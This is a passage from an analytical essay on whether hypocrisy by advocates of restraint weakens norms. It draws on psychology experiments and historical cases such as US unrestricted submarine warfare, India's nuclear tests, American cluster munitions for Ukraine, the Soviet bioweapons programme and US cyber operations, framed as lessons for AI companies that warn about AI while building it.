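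Attari and her colleagues found similar effects for male and female researchers. Participants' politics affected their attitudes towards the researchers, but had an additional effect on only one of their intentions, using public transport. The team later wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* that participants cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about flying, even though flying contributes much more to a researcher's footprint. An audience may therefore punish an advocate for the breach it finds easiest to picture and overlook a more harmful one.

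Indiana University's *Study shows individual climate action boosts systemic change* (2019) describes the team's separate test of support for policies, in which 3,600 participants each read one of six policy proposals. They were more likely to support a policy if the researcher advocating it had a small carbon footprint. A large footprint therefore reduced support for the proposed policy as well as the researcher's credibility, as the strong claim about norm advocates predicts. In a second study, researchers who had cut their emissions regained most of the credibility they had lost because of a large footprint.

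The 2019 result is the best experimental evidence here that an advocate's conduct can weaken support for a rule. But it doesn't isolate the effect of hypocrisy, because it only compares advocates with one another. People who care about the climate might also think less of a neighbour who wastes energy but doesn't advocate saving it. The reformed researchers had also changed their behaviour, so their recovery is little evidence that an advocate that intends to keep the technology would recover too.

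### Who minds the hypocrisy

*Climate Hypocrisy Attacks Are Bipartisan, but Their Impact Is Unequal* (Niella, Navajas and Deroy, 2025) addressed the gap in Attari's design by including people who did harm without preaching. Its two experiments involved 962 Americans, 256 of whom read stories about everyday conduct. In one story, Sofia drove to work every day for a month. Half of these readers were also told that she had urged her co-workers to switch to bicycles, and the other half were told instead that she lived in a city apartment.

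Participants rated how right it was for a character to drive to work, on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The average rating was 4.44, slightly above the midpoint, when she hadn't told others not to drive to work, and 2.53 when she had. The difference was largest among people who opposed climate policies and shrank as support for those policies rose.

The opposite result was quite plausible. A later version of the paper, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, explains that groups often judge their own deviant members especially harshly, so supporters might have been angrier at someone who embarrassed the cause. Opponents, however, could use the hypocrisy to feel morally superior to people who lectured them, and the results favour this explanation. Supporters may also have had less room to react, since many would have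 disapproved of the driving anyway.

The second experiment, with 706 participants, used invented social media posts about politicians who promoted fossil fuels, used private jets or backed the meat industry. The penalty for hypocrisy was smaller than in the first experiment, at 0.66 points, with average ratings of 3.49 for politicians who had not preached and 2.83 for those who had. Participants rated politicians from the other side 0.57 points lower, whether or not those politicians had preached. Reading about hypocrisy also raised anger, worry and frustration by about ten points on a hundred-point scale.

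Reading about hypocrisy made no difference to donations. Participants divided an imaginary $100 between an environmental charity, a group that denies climate change and a neutral charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice for real. Those who had read about hypocrites gave almost exactly as much to the environmental charity as those who had read about ordinary wrongdoers. Niella and colleagues point out that the charities had no connection with the politicians, so participants had little reason to punish them. Still, the result is a reason not to read too much into participants' angry answers.

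How this pattern affects an advocate of restraint depends on whom the advocate needs to persuade. Existing supporters may largely overlook the breach. The people most offended already disliked the rule, and some of them would have rejected the advocate's case anyway. But an emerging norm has to win over people beyond its original supporters, and an advocate can't do that if only those supporters forgive the breach.

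### Companies that contradict their statements

People often judge companies much as they judge individuals. Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) review this research in *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* and argue that an audience condemns a speaker only if it notices that words and deeds differ and takes the difference to mean that the speaker is claiming moral credit they haven't earned. A company that breaks a promise because it ran out of money may seem unreliable without seeming hypocritical.

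Companies risk damaging their reputations when their conduct contradicts their stated values, a finding the review attributes to Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) among others. Effron and colleagues describe a study of companies caught backdating stock options, which means pretending that executives' options were granted earlier to make them more valuable. Share prices fell further at companies that had advertised initiatives on good corporate governance than at those whose social initiatives concerned something else. Unlike most survey participants, the investors had money at stake. But companies choose their own initiatives, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

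The same review also has evidence that breaking one's own rules does not always damage credibility. In one study, shareholders rewarded companies for announcing governance reforms whether or not the companies carried them out, perhaps because the shareholders never found out. Past support for a value can also protect people from criticism when it is unclear whether they have violated it. Overweight people preferred health advice from doctors who rarely exercised, possibly because those doctors seemed less judgemental. Advocates who struggle with their own rule may similarly seem to understand how hard it is to follow. But a doctor's lack of exercise does not harm anyone else's health, while a company that builds a dangerous product may endanger people who never bought it.

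Employees can seem hypocritical even when they do good in private. In a study described by the British Psychological Society, 317 people living in London, from more than 60 countries, read about workers at harmful organisations. One worker at a factory farm that abused animals donated money anonymously, either to improve animal welfare or to help high-school students. Participants tended to regard being bad in public but good in private as hypocritical. False signalling can't easily explain this, because the gifts were anonymous. Effron's broader idea of undeserved moral credit can explain it if that credit includes feeling better about oneself. A safety researcher who donates part of a frontier lab salary to campaigns against the lab's products might meet the same reaction.

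### Governments and their excuses

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, tested how well an accused government can defend itself. About 2,800 Americans and 285 officials with foreign policy experience imagined a country, five years in the future, whose troops may have invaded a neighbour, and another that had jailed members of opposition groups. The government either declined to comment or gave one of three replies, and in some versions a United Nations expert body then rebutted it. In the invasion story, the government blamed separatists, dismissed the norms against using force as obsolete, or claimed self-defence against countries that harboured terrorists.

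Participants then said how far they supported measures such as public condemnation and economic sanctions. The researchers combined the answers into a single measure of willingness to punish and compared each reply with a refusal to comment:

| The government's reply | American public | Public after a UN rebuttal | Officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We didn't do it" | Fell by 0.16 | Back to the level for no comment | Probably fell |
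| "The rule is out of date" | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| "The rule doesn't apply here" | Fell by 0.28 | Still lower than for no comment | Fell |

These effects are modest, since a drop of 0.16 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Claiming an exception still had about 50 per cent more effect than the country's record of obeying international law. Claiming an exception worked by reducing outrage, while denial worked by making people less certain of what had happened. The UN was better able to counter denials than claims of an exception.

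These replies roughly match a concealed breach, an open reversal and building to steer. If the results carry over, building to steer has the most effective excuse of the three, and an authoritative rebuttal would only partly undo its effect. This fits poorly with Huppert's finding that people punish those who defend exceptions. One possible reason for the difference is that Johnson announced his exception in advance, as a general principle, while the governments in these stories cited particular circumstances afterwards.

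Morse and Pratt did not present the accused governments as champions of the rules they broke, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same excuse would work for an advocate. It also measured how much people wanted to punish the governments, and people may not want to punish a government even if they no longer believe it.

The officials' answers are useful because officials help decide how states respond, but the sample is limited. The researchers messaged about 22,000 LinkedIn users, and only 2 per cent took part. More than half of the final sample were American. Officials from richer countries such as Britain and Canada seemed more receptive to claimed exceptions, while those from countries such as India and Nigeria seemed more receptive to denials, but the differences were not statistically significant.

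### From short stories to lasting influence

None of these experiments concerned a company that warns about AI and also builds it, and even the closest ones differ in important ways. The honest hypocrites in Jordan's experiments admit their conduct but don't defend it, the researchers in Attari's have large carbon footprints but don't argue that flying helps the climate, and the governments in Morse and Pratt's claim exceptions to rules they never championed. A better test would vary whether a company had warned about AI, whether it built AI, and whether it said that doing so made AI safer. It would separately measure trust in the company, belief in the danger and support for a rule binding every company.

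Most of the participants were Americans answering online questionnaires, often for small payments, and their responses may not predict opinion in other countries. According to Kellogg Insight, people in cultures that prize independence tend to call out hypocrites more often than people in cultures that stress interdependence. Gruffydd-Jones's experiments on American racism produced opposite results in China and India.

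The short stories in these experiments also leave no doubt about facts that are usually disputed. Participants know that Sofia drove to work and that Johnson lied, and they learn it within a minute of reading what each had preached. Real audiences may never hear of a breach, or may hear of it years later from a rival government. They also know other things about the advocate, which should weaken the effect of any single contradiction. But newspapers can repeat a damaging story for months, and none of these experiments reproduces that.

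Almost all the outcomes were opinions or intentions recorded minutes after participants finished reading. Attari and her colleagues left open whether the effects on credibility last and whether a scientist's private conduct influences lawmakers. A defence minister deciding whether to copy a rival's weapon has advisers, a budget and a view of the threat, and may regard the rival's hypocrisy as irrelevant.

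## Governments that condemned a weapon or practice and then took it up

The people in those experiments responded within minutes. Foreign governments have years to punish a hypocrite, ignore it or copy it, and some of the best-known breaches happened long enough ago that we can see what other governments did. In three cases, involving submarines, nuclear tests and cluster munitions, a government more or less openly did what it had condemned. In two others, involving germ weapons and hacking, a government kept calling for restraint while secretly breaking its own rule.

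### The United States and submarine warfare

Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink a merchant vessel only after stopping it, searching it and getting everyone aboard to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target. In February 1915 Germany declared that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning, a practice known as unrestricted submarine warfare. It later curbed the campaign, but resumed it in February 1917. President Woodrow Wilson called the campaign "a warfare against mankind" when he asked Congress to declare war that April.

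The United States kept up its opposition in peacetime, and at the London Naval Conference of 1930 it supported abolishing submarines, arguing that they "revolted the conscience of the world" (Lieber Institute, *The Silent Service*, 2025). The conference settled for Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which required submarines to follow the same rules as surface vessels when dealing with merchant ships. A 1936 protocol, which Germany also accepted, confirmed the rule.

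On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, issued the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a history by the submariner Joel Holwitt, describes the order as reversing a principle that had guided American foreign policy since the country's founding.

Navy leaders had discussed the reversal privately before it suddenly became public. Wisecup (2010), reviewing Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*, relates that an American admiral had recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan in March 1941 and that the navy's General Board had rejected the idea. Stark kept the memorandum. He knew the State Department would never consent, so he didn't ask. He made his intentions clear to the commander of the Asiatic Fleet, in the Philippines, by letter and through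 a trusted officer. No record seems to exist of the country's civilian leaders taking part in the decision.

Yet the US Navy had taken seriously the old rule against torpedoing merchant ships without warning. Its submarine captains had trained to fight fast, armoured warships, and many thought other navies would hunt them down as pirates if they broke the rule. They had to invent most of their tactics against merchant shipping during the war. A norm can evidently shape how an organisation trains and thinks, and still be abandoned after one short order.

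Few governments could credibly complain, because Germany was already sinking ships without warning and the British Admiralty had announced in May 1940 that its forces would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. New Zealand's Evening Star carried an American defence of the decision in *Unrestricted Warfare* (1946). The speaker said that obeying the treaty would have been the easy course but would have lengthened the war and the casualty lists.

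The American record then became evidence at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz, the former commander of Germany's submarines. His lawyer, the German naval judge Otto Kranzbühler, wanted sworn testimony from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Harbin says in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* that Kranzbühler got the idea from a book about the Pacific war that he found in an American library. After a long argument, the American judge Francis Biddle insisted on sending Nimitz the questions.

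Kranzbühler read out Nimitz's answers on 2 July 1946, and they appear in the trial transcript on Project Gutenberg. Nimitz said American submarines had attacked merchant ships without warning since the first day of the war, except for hospital ships and vessels with safe conduct. The submarines had generally not rescued survivors when doing so would have created undue additional danger or kept them from their mission, though they had rescued people in many cases. Nimitz also said Japan's attacks without warning on 7 December justified the order. He may not have known that Stark had been preparing for it months earlier.

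Kranzbühler used the Americans' conduct as evidence of the meaning of a rule they had once advocated, and took care not to accuse them of anything. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes his statement that they had acted "strictly in accordance with International Law" and that the German case raised the same question about what the 1930 agreement covered. In his closing speech, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, he argued that wartime practice can create new law, and quoted the chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, who had written that international law grows through the actions of governments.

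The judges accepted only part of this. According to the judgment, as PHDN reproduces it, they found that Dönitz had violated the protocol by ordering his crews to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones and not to rescue survivors. They said the protocol explicitly required a captain who could not rescue the crew to let the merchant ship pass. But they did not count these violations when setting his sentence, because of the Admiralty's order and Nimitz's answers. They sentenced him to ten years for other offences.

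According to Citizendium, this was the only time the tribunal accepted a *tu quoque* ("you too") defence. The defence did not prevent a guilty verdict, but it spared Dönitz punishment for the practice. The Allies had lost some of their standing to punish it, but the rule against it remained valid. Some American professionals did not much want Dönitz punished anyway. Three US naval officers who attended the trial called the prosecution of military men its "one distinct anomaly", according to the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*.

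Harbin thinks the sentence turned breaking the protocol into an "unpunishable offense". The protocol still binds the United States, and under the US Navy's handbook, submarines should still search for survivors after an engagement unless a rescue would create undue danger or prevent the mission. Captains can also disregard the protocol if the enemy has made merchant shipping part of its war effort and compliance would put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent the mission. In a major war, those exceptions could cover most targets.

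The norm therefore survives mainly as written law, but American hypocrisy did not cause its decline. German and British forces had broken with the old practice before Stark sent his order, and all three countries had found that submarines were much less effective when they followed it. A country that had never campaigned against such warfare would have damaged the rule about as much by joining in.

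### India and nuclear tests

India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. (Ganguly dates the proposal to 1953.) The proposal was an early step towards a comprehensive test ban, and India remained one of the most persistent advocates of nuclear disarmament for decades.

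The Nuclear Museum records that Nehru called the bomb a "symbol of evil" but also said that if India were ever forced to use nuclear energy for non-peaceful purposes, "pious sentiments" would probably not prevent it. India joined the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. It also helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but refused to sign because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred all others from having them.

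On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test* (2015) says the test later turned out to be part of a weapons programme. India disclosed the explosion but was much less open about its purpose, so the case combines an open reversal with a concealed breach.

Other governments responded by making nuclear technology harder to get. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *India's Responsible Nuclear Exceptionalism*. Canada stopped nuclear cooperation with India, and a 1978 American law led the United States to do the same. Exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members agree on common conditions for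 nuclear sales.

These heavy penalties had little to do with Nehru's speeches. Canada and the United States were angry because India had made a bomb with equipment it had received for peaceful use. They would have had the same complaint against a country that had never mentioned disarmament. According to ADST, the backlash was so sharp partly because India, unlike the five recognised nuclear powers, had no permanent seat on the Security Council.

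India lost its influence over the test ban in 1996, two years before its next nuclear tests. In 1993 it co-sponsored a United Nations resolution in favour of a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but by 1996 it was blocking the text in Geneva, arguing that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Other governments took the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against. The Arms Control Association's *The Legacy of India's Nuclear Weapons Test*, a hostile account, accuses India of taking an active part in every such negotiation while refusing any substantial restraint on itself.

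India conducted five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998. In a letter to President Clinton, which *The New York Times* published, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified them by pointing to China and Pakistan. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month. On 6 June the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, demanded that both countries stop testing, and urged them to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty without conditions. The United States, Japan and several other countries imposed sanctions.

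The United States began easing its sanctions on India within months of imposing them, and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted help in Afghanistan. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India. Three years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was formed in response to India's first test, exempted India from its usual conditions. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* notes that India still has this waiver although it belongs to neither the NPT nor the test-ban treaty.

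India found it easier to obtain nuclear trade than membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When the group's members met in Seoul in June 2016, they could not agree on whether to admit India. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, attributes the disagreement more to the group's origins in India's 1974 nuclear test than to India's application. In his account, the test still affected how India was treated more than forty years later, though China's opposition also had obvious strategic motives.

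The norm against nuclear testing that Nehru had wanted gained ground despite India's own tests. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but testing became rare. India announced a moratorium immediately after its 1998 tests, and from 1999 to 2024 North Korea was the only country to explode a nuclear device.

### American cluster munitions for Ukraine

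A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Some fail to explode and lie in fields for years, killing farmers and children. A 2008 convention bans the weapons, but the United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined it. In 2019 the United States told the United Nations that it did not accept the convention as "an emerging norm", according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2022).

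American officials spoke differently about cluster munitions when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 28 February 2022, asked about Russia's reported use of cluster bombs, the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, said that, if true, "it would potentially be a war crime". The Nation's *Cluster Bombs Are "War-Crime" Weapons* later used the exchange against the administration. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munitions Use in Ukraine 2022* records that on 2 March the American ambassador to the United Nations, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, listed cluster munitions among weapons with "no place on the battlefield".

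Her mission struck out those words within hours and added a footnote saying that the weapons are unlawful when "directed against civilians", which Pomper (2024) calls a much narrower statement. Responsible Statecraft (2022) drew attention to the edit at the time, sixteen months before Washington sent any cluster munitions to Ukraine, but most people who heard the original remark never read the footnote. If the norm is that nobody should use cluster munitions at all, the United States therefore advocated it for only a few hours.

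On 7 July 2023 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended the decision to send American cluster shells to Ukraine. He argued in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) that Ukraine was firing ordinary shells faster than factories could replace them and would lose more civilians if its guns stopped firing. He said that no more than 2.5 per cent of the American bomblets would fail to explode, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of Russia's. He added that Ukraine would use them on its own land, had promised in writing to keep them away from civilian areas, and would have to clear that land anyway.

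When a reporter read him Thomas-Greenfield's original words, Sullivan replied that Russia was attacking a sovereign country and striking civilian targets. He denied arguing "They do it, so we'll do it." His reply was the type of excuse that did best in Morse and Pratt's experiment, a claim by the accused government that the rule doesn't apply to its case. But the transfer also broke a rule Washington had set for itself. Congress had long barred exports of cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded, and the ICBL-CMC, the campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, reported that Biden used a presidential waiver to get round the limit.

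The contradiction was useful to Moscow. TASS's *Russian diplomat posts video of former White House spokeswoman criticizing cluster bombs* reports that Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, posted the video of Psaki online the same day. She was unlikely to be defending the ban, because Russian forces had been firing cluster munitions since the start of the invasion.

American allies were uncomfortable but did little about it. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2023) reported concern from Canada, Spain and New Zealand, while Britain's prime minister said only that his country had signed the convention. Germany said it would not send cluster munitions itself. A year later, the German broadcaster ARD reported that American cluster munitions had crossed Germany on their way to Ukraine. Humanity & Inclusion's *Lithuania Abandons Cluster Munition Ban* says this might amount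 to assistance the convention forbids. Washington had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025).

### The countries that left the treaties

In September 2023 Lithuania joined the other members of the cluster munition convention in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", according to Just Security's *Lithuania Leaving Cluster Munition Treaty*. Ten months later its parliament voted to leave the convention. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned it. The International Committee of the Red Cross said no state had ever renounced a global humanitarian treaty before.

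In December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, which was using mines against the Russian invasion, announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for this. About 160 countries remain parties to the treaty.

Most of these governments had followed the norm more than they had advocated for it. None was in the small group that led the campaign for the landmine treaty, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. Lithuania's 2023 condemnation makes it the clearest exception. Its reversal was more complete than the American one, since Sullivan claimed an exception for Ukraine's circumstances while Lithuania rejected the ban for itself.

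The five countries that left the landmine treaty all border Russia, and all five cited the Russian threat as their reason. The withdrawals came after the United States had sent Ukraine cluster munitions and, in November 2024, decided to send it anti-personnel mines, two years after Biden had restricted their use outside Korea. But if American hypocrisy had discredited these treaties, members far from Russia should have been leaving too.

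The cluster munition convention has otherwise kept its members. It had 112 in September 2026, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). The same source lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as users of the weapons in 2025 and counts 1,063 people killed or injured that year, 87 per cent of them civilians and most of them in Ukraine. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that members destroyed more unexploded bomblets in 2024 than in any of the previous five years. The norm seems to hold in countries that feel safe but not in those that are at war or fear one.

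### The Soviet Union and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union helped draft it and became one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official text and membership records. The other two were Britain and the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969.

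Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that the programme comprised 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large military test site. Three ministries, including those of health and agriculture, ran some of them, and Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian, ran others.

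Some of the more sensational claims about the Soviet biological weapons programme are doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists describes refrigerated missile warheads that would scatter bomblets over a target, and at least twenty tons of smallpox to load into them. But according to the Federation's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the standard history of the programme concludes that no such bomblet system for the SS-18 missile was ever completed.

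In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980, but Soviet officials repeated the explanation and some eminent Western scientists found it plausible. For more than a decade the Soviet Union kept its place as a guardian of the Biological Weapons Convention with very little damage to its reputation, because nobody could prove that it was developing biological weapons.

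Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments now had good evidence of a massive violation, which they raised privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a senior American official later said Gorbachev had "ducked" the issue. Neither government wanted to disrupt the end of the Cold War. This fits Farrell and Finnemore's claim that governments often knowingly ignore hypocrisy for as long as it suits them.

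Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's successor in the Kremlin, told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992 and banned it by decree that April. The Jamestown Foundation notes that he also admitted that the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from an accident at a military laboratory. The American official said that raising the matter with Yeltsin had "dramatic" results, but that Washington did not accept all of the Russian account. Yeltsin's candour did him no obvious harm, and the United States later gave Russia money to secure its weapons and employ its weapons scientists.

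Yeltsin's admissions about biological weapons are a poor test of how the world treats an exposed hypocrite, because he was confessing to his predecessors' crimes. *Biological Weapons*, an article in the French journal *Politique étrangère*, says that he also acknowledged failing to close the programmes down, and later Russian governments retreated from his admissions.

No one can say for certain why the Soviet Union ran its secret programme. The government never had to justify it publicly, and even the 900-page history could not establish its purpose or intended targets. One theory is that American disinformation prompted the decision by encouraging Moscow to think the United States was cheating too. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists and concluded that the disinformation had made no difference to the decision.

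The Biological Weapons Convention survived the exposure of its largest known violation. It needed only 22 ratifications to enter into force in 1975, and more than 180 countries now belong. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons. But the convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American defence and commercial secrets at risk.

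Russia still presents itself as a guardian of the Biological Weapons Convention. In a statement carried by Embassy Life, it says that as a depositary it "consistently implements all its provisions" and accuses the United States of suspicious military research in former Soviet republics. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes Western officials' doubts about Russia's own compliance. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-backed laboratories in Ukraine in November 2022, only China voted with it. Ten members abstained, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Russia's past may have lost it some votes, but its ongoing invasion of Ukraine may have done so too.

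### The United States in cyberspace

In January 2010, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton condemned censorship and online surveillance of dissidents in a speech on internet freedom. She said that countries and individuals who carry out cyberattacks should face consequences and international condemnation. American diplomats spent the next few years promoting an open internet and urging China to stop hacking foreign companies.

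By then the United States was already attacking Iran's nuclear programme with a computer worm, Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in June 2010. It made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at destructive speeds while showing operators normal readings, and probably wrecked about a thousand machines. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but the US government never officially admitted this.

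Documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking in June 2013 showed the agency collecting communications on an enormous scale, including those of friendly governments. In September, Brazilian television reported that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company, Petrobras. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington and told the UN General Assembly that the spying violated international law.

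Brazil then joined Germany, whose chancellor's phone the NSA had also monitored, in proposing a UN resolution on "the right to privacy in the digital age". The United States and its closest intelligence partners worked to soften the text, in particular a passage that treated mass surveillance abroad as a human rights violation. The United States accepted the weaker version, presumably because voting against a privacy resolution would have looked worse, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2013.

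There were also material losses. That same month Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a contract worth about $4.5 billion, and an unnamed official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined it for the Americans. The Swedish jets were also cheaper. In October 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the arrangement under which thousands of American companies moved Europeans' personal data across the Atlantic, citing American agencies' access to it, and the companies had to find another legal basis for the transfers.

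But the damage to relations was limited. In January 2014 President Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security reason, and extended some privacy protections to foreigners. This was roughly what Drezner recommends, admitting the mistake and promising to do better. Rousseff made an official visit to Washington in June 2015, less than two years after canceling an earlier one.

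The United States also won two agreements on cyberspace in 2015 that it had wanted for years. In July a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including China and Russia, endorsed voluntary norms under a Brazilian chair. One was that governments should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime, a rule that Stuxnet might well have broken. In September Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The G20 adopted the same principle that November.

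The second agreement, with China, was easier for Washington because it relied on a distinction that Washington had drawn in its own favor. American officials insisted that they spied for national security and never to benefit American companies. The agreement banned commercial theft but not the practices Snowden had exposed. The reports about Petrobras had made the distinction harder to believe, but Xi accepted it.

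China had reasons to accept the agreement that were unrelated to American moral standing. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit American officials told reporters they were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. The agreement's apparent success may also owe something to earlier events. The security company FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, when Xi was reorganising the military and cracking down on corruption.

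### Openness, excuses and survival

| Case | How openly the advocate acted | Reason it gave | The norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine warfare | Planned in secret, open once the war began | Japan's attack without warning | Still law, with wide exceptions |
| Indian nuclear tests | Announced, but with a disguised purpose in 1974 | Peaceful use in 1974, security in 1998 | Treaty not in force, but tests rare |
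| US cluster munitions | Open | Ukraine was short of shells | One withdrawal, heavy use by non-members |
| Soviet biological weapons | Hidden for about twenty years | None | Almost universal, without inspections |
| US hacking and surveillance | Hidden until leaks | National security | New voluntary rules, while spying continues |

The ban on biological weapons survived a concealed breach, while the submarine rule suffered after an open reversal. Both outcomes would be expected if open reversals mainly damage norms and concealed breaches mainly damage reputations. Nuclear testing doesn't fit this pattern. India first tested a weapon under a false description and then tested more openly in 1998, yet the norm against testing grew stronger after the second breach. India also said in 1998 that it would conduct no further tests, so it partly accepted the norm even as it broke it.

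Other governments' circumstances predict whether a norm will hold better than the advocate's candour does. The submarine rule failed when several navies at war needed the weapon for the same purpose. The landmine ban lost members that border Russia. By contrast, few governments have ever thought germ weapons would help them much, which probably did more for that treaty than Soviet sincerity could have.

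Power is the obvious alternative explanation for what happened to the advocates themselves, and India and Pakistan provide an unusually good test of it. They tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other, and Resolution 1172 made the same demands of both, but India had been calling for a test ban for 44 years. If listeners punish hypocrisy in addition to the conduct itself, India should have been punished more than Pakistan or recovered more slowly, but neither happened. The United States wanted a counterweight to China and obtained an exemption for India in 2008. When Pakistan asked for a similar deal, Washington refused.

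The comparison has flaws. Pakistan had also advocated restraint, proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia since 1974. Its leading weapons scientist, A. Q. Khan, had also sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, which was reason enough to refuse Pakistan an exemption. So seeming hypocritical may well have hurt India somewhat, but within ten years its strategic value had outweighed the harm.

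Power does not explain every case. The victorious Allies could have punished Dönitz at Nuremberg for whatever they liked, and Germany had no means of objecting. Their judges found him guilty of breaking the submarine rules but declined to punish him for it, because British and American forces had done much the same. An advocate's conduct counted there because the judges had to give public reasons for their sentence, which the US government did not have to do when it chose between India and Pakistan.

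## Governments that gave up a capability and then asked others to do the same

If a government loses influence over others by acquiring a weapon, it should regain some by giving the weapon up. The United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, South Africa later dismantled a nuclear arsenal, and the United States renounced destructive anti-satellite tests in 2022. All three steps preceded campaigns for wider restraint. The more a government sacrificed, the more its renunciation counts as a costly signal.

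### The United States and germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. The arsenal included two types of agent that killed people, three that incapacitated them and two that attacked crops, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). In February 1970 Nixon also gave up toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

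Nixon also asked the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had supported the protocol's aims for decades without joining it. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said ratification would "reinforce our continuing advocacy of international constraints" on these weapons. He backed a British draft treaty against biological weapons too. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

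The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons. It kept its nuclear weapons, and chemical weapons for retaliation. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that the review behind the decision began with a recommendation from Nixon's own defence secretary, Melvin Laird.

The United States may even have gained from Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* discusses the theory that he was reacting to a 1968 accident in Utah that killed 3,000 sheep, but notes that the cause was nerve gas, not a germ weapon. It finds it more plausible that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire germ weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A government with no moral objection to germ warfare could have made the same choice for that reason,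 so the decision was weak evidence of sincerity.

The United States could hardly have sponsored a ban on possessing germ weapons while it kept a stockpile, so giving up its own weapons removed an obstacle to the treaty. But the American example did not restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, which signed the treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. Most of the countries that did comply had no germ weapons to give up.

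### South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

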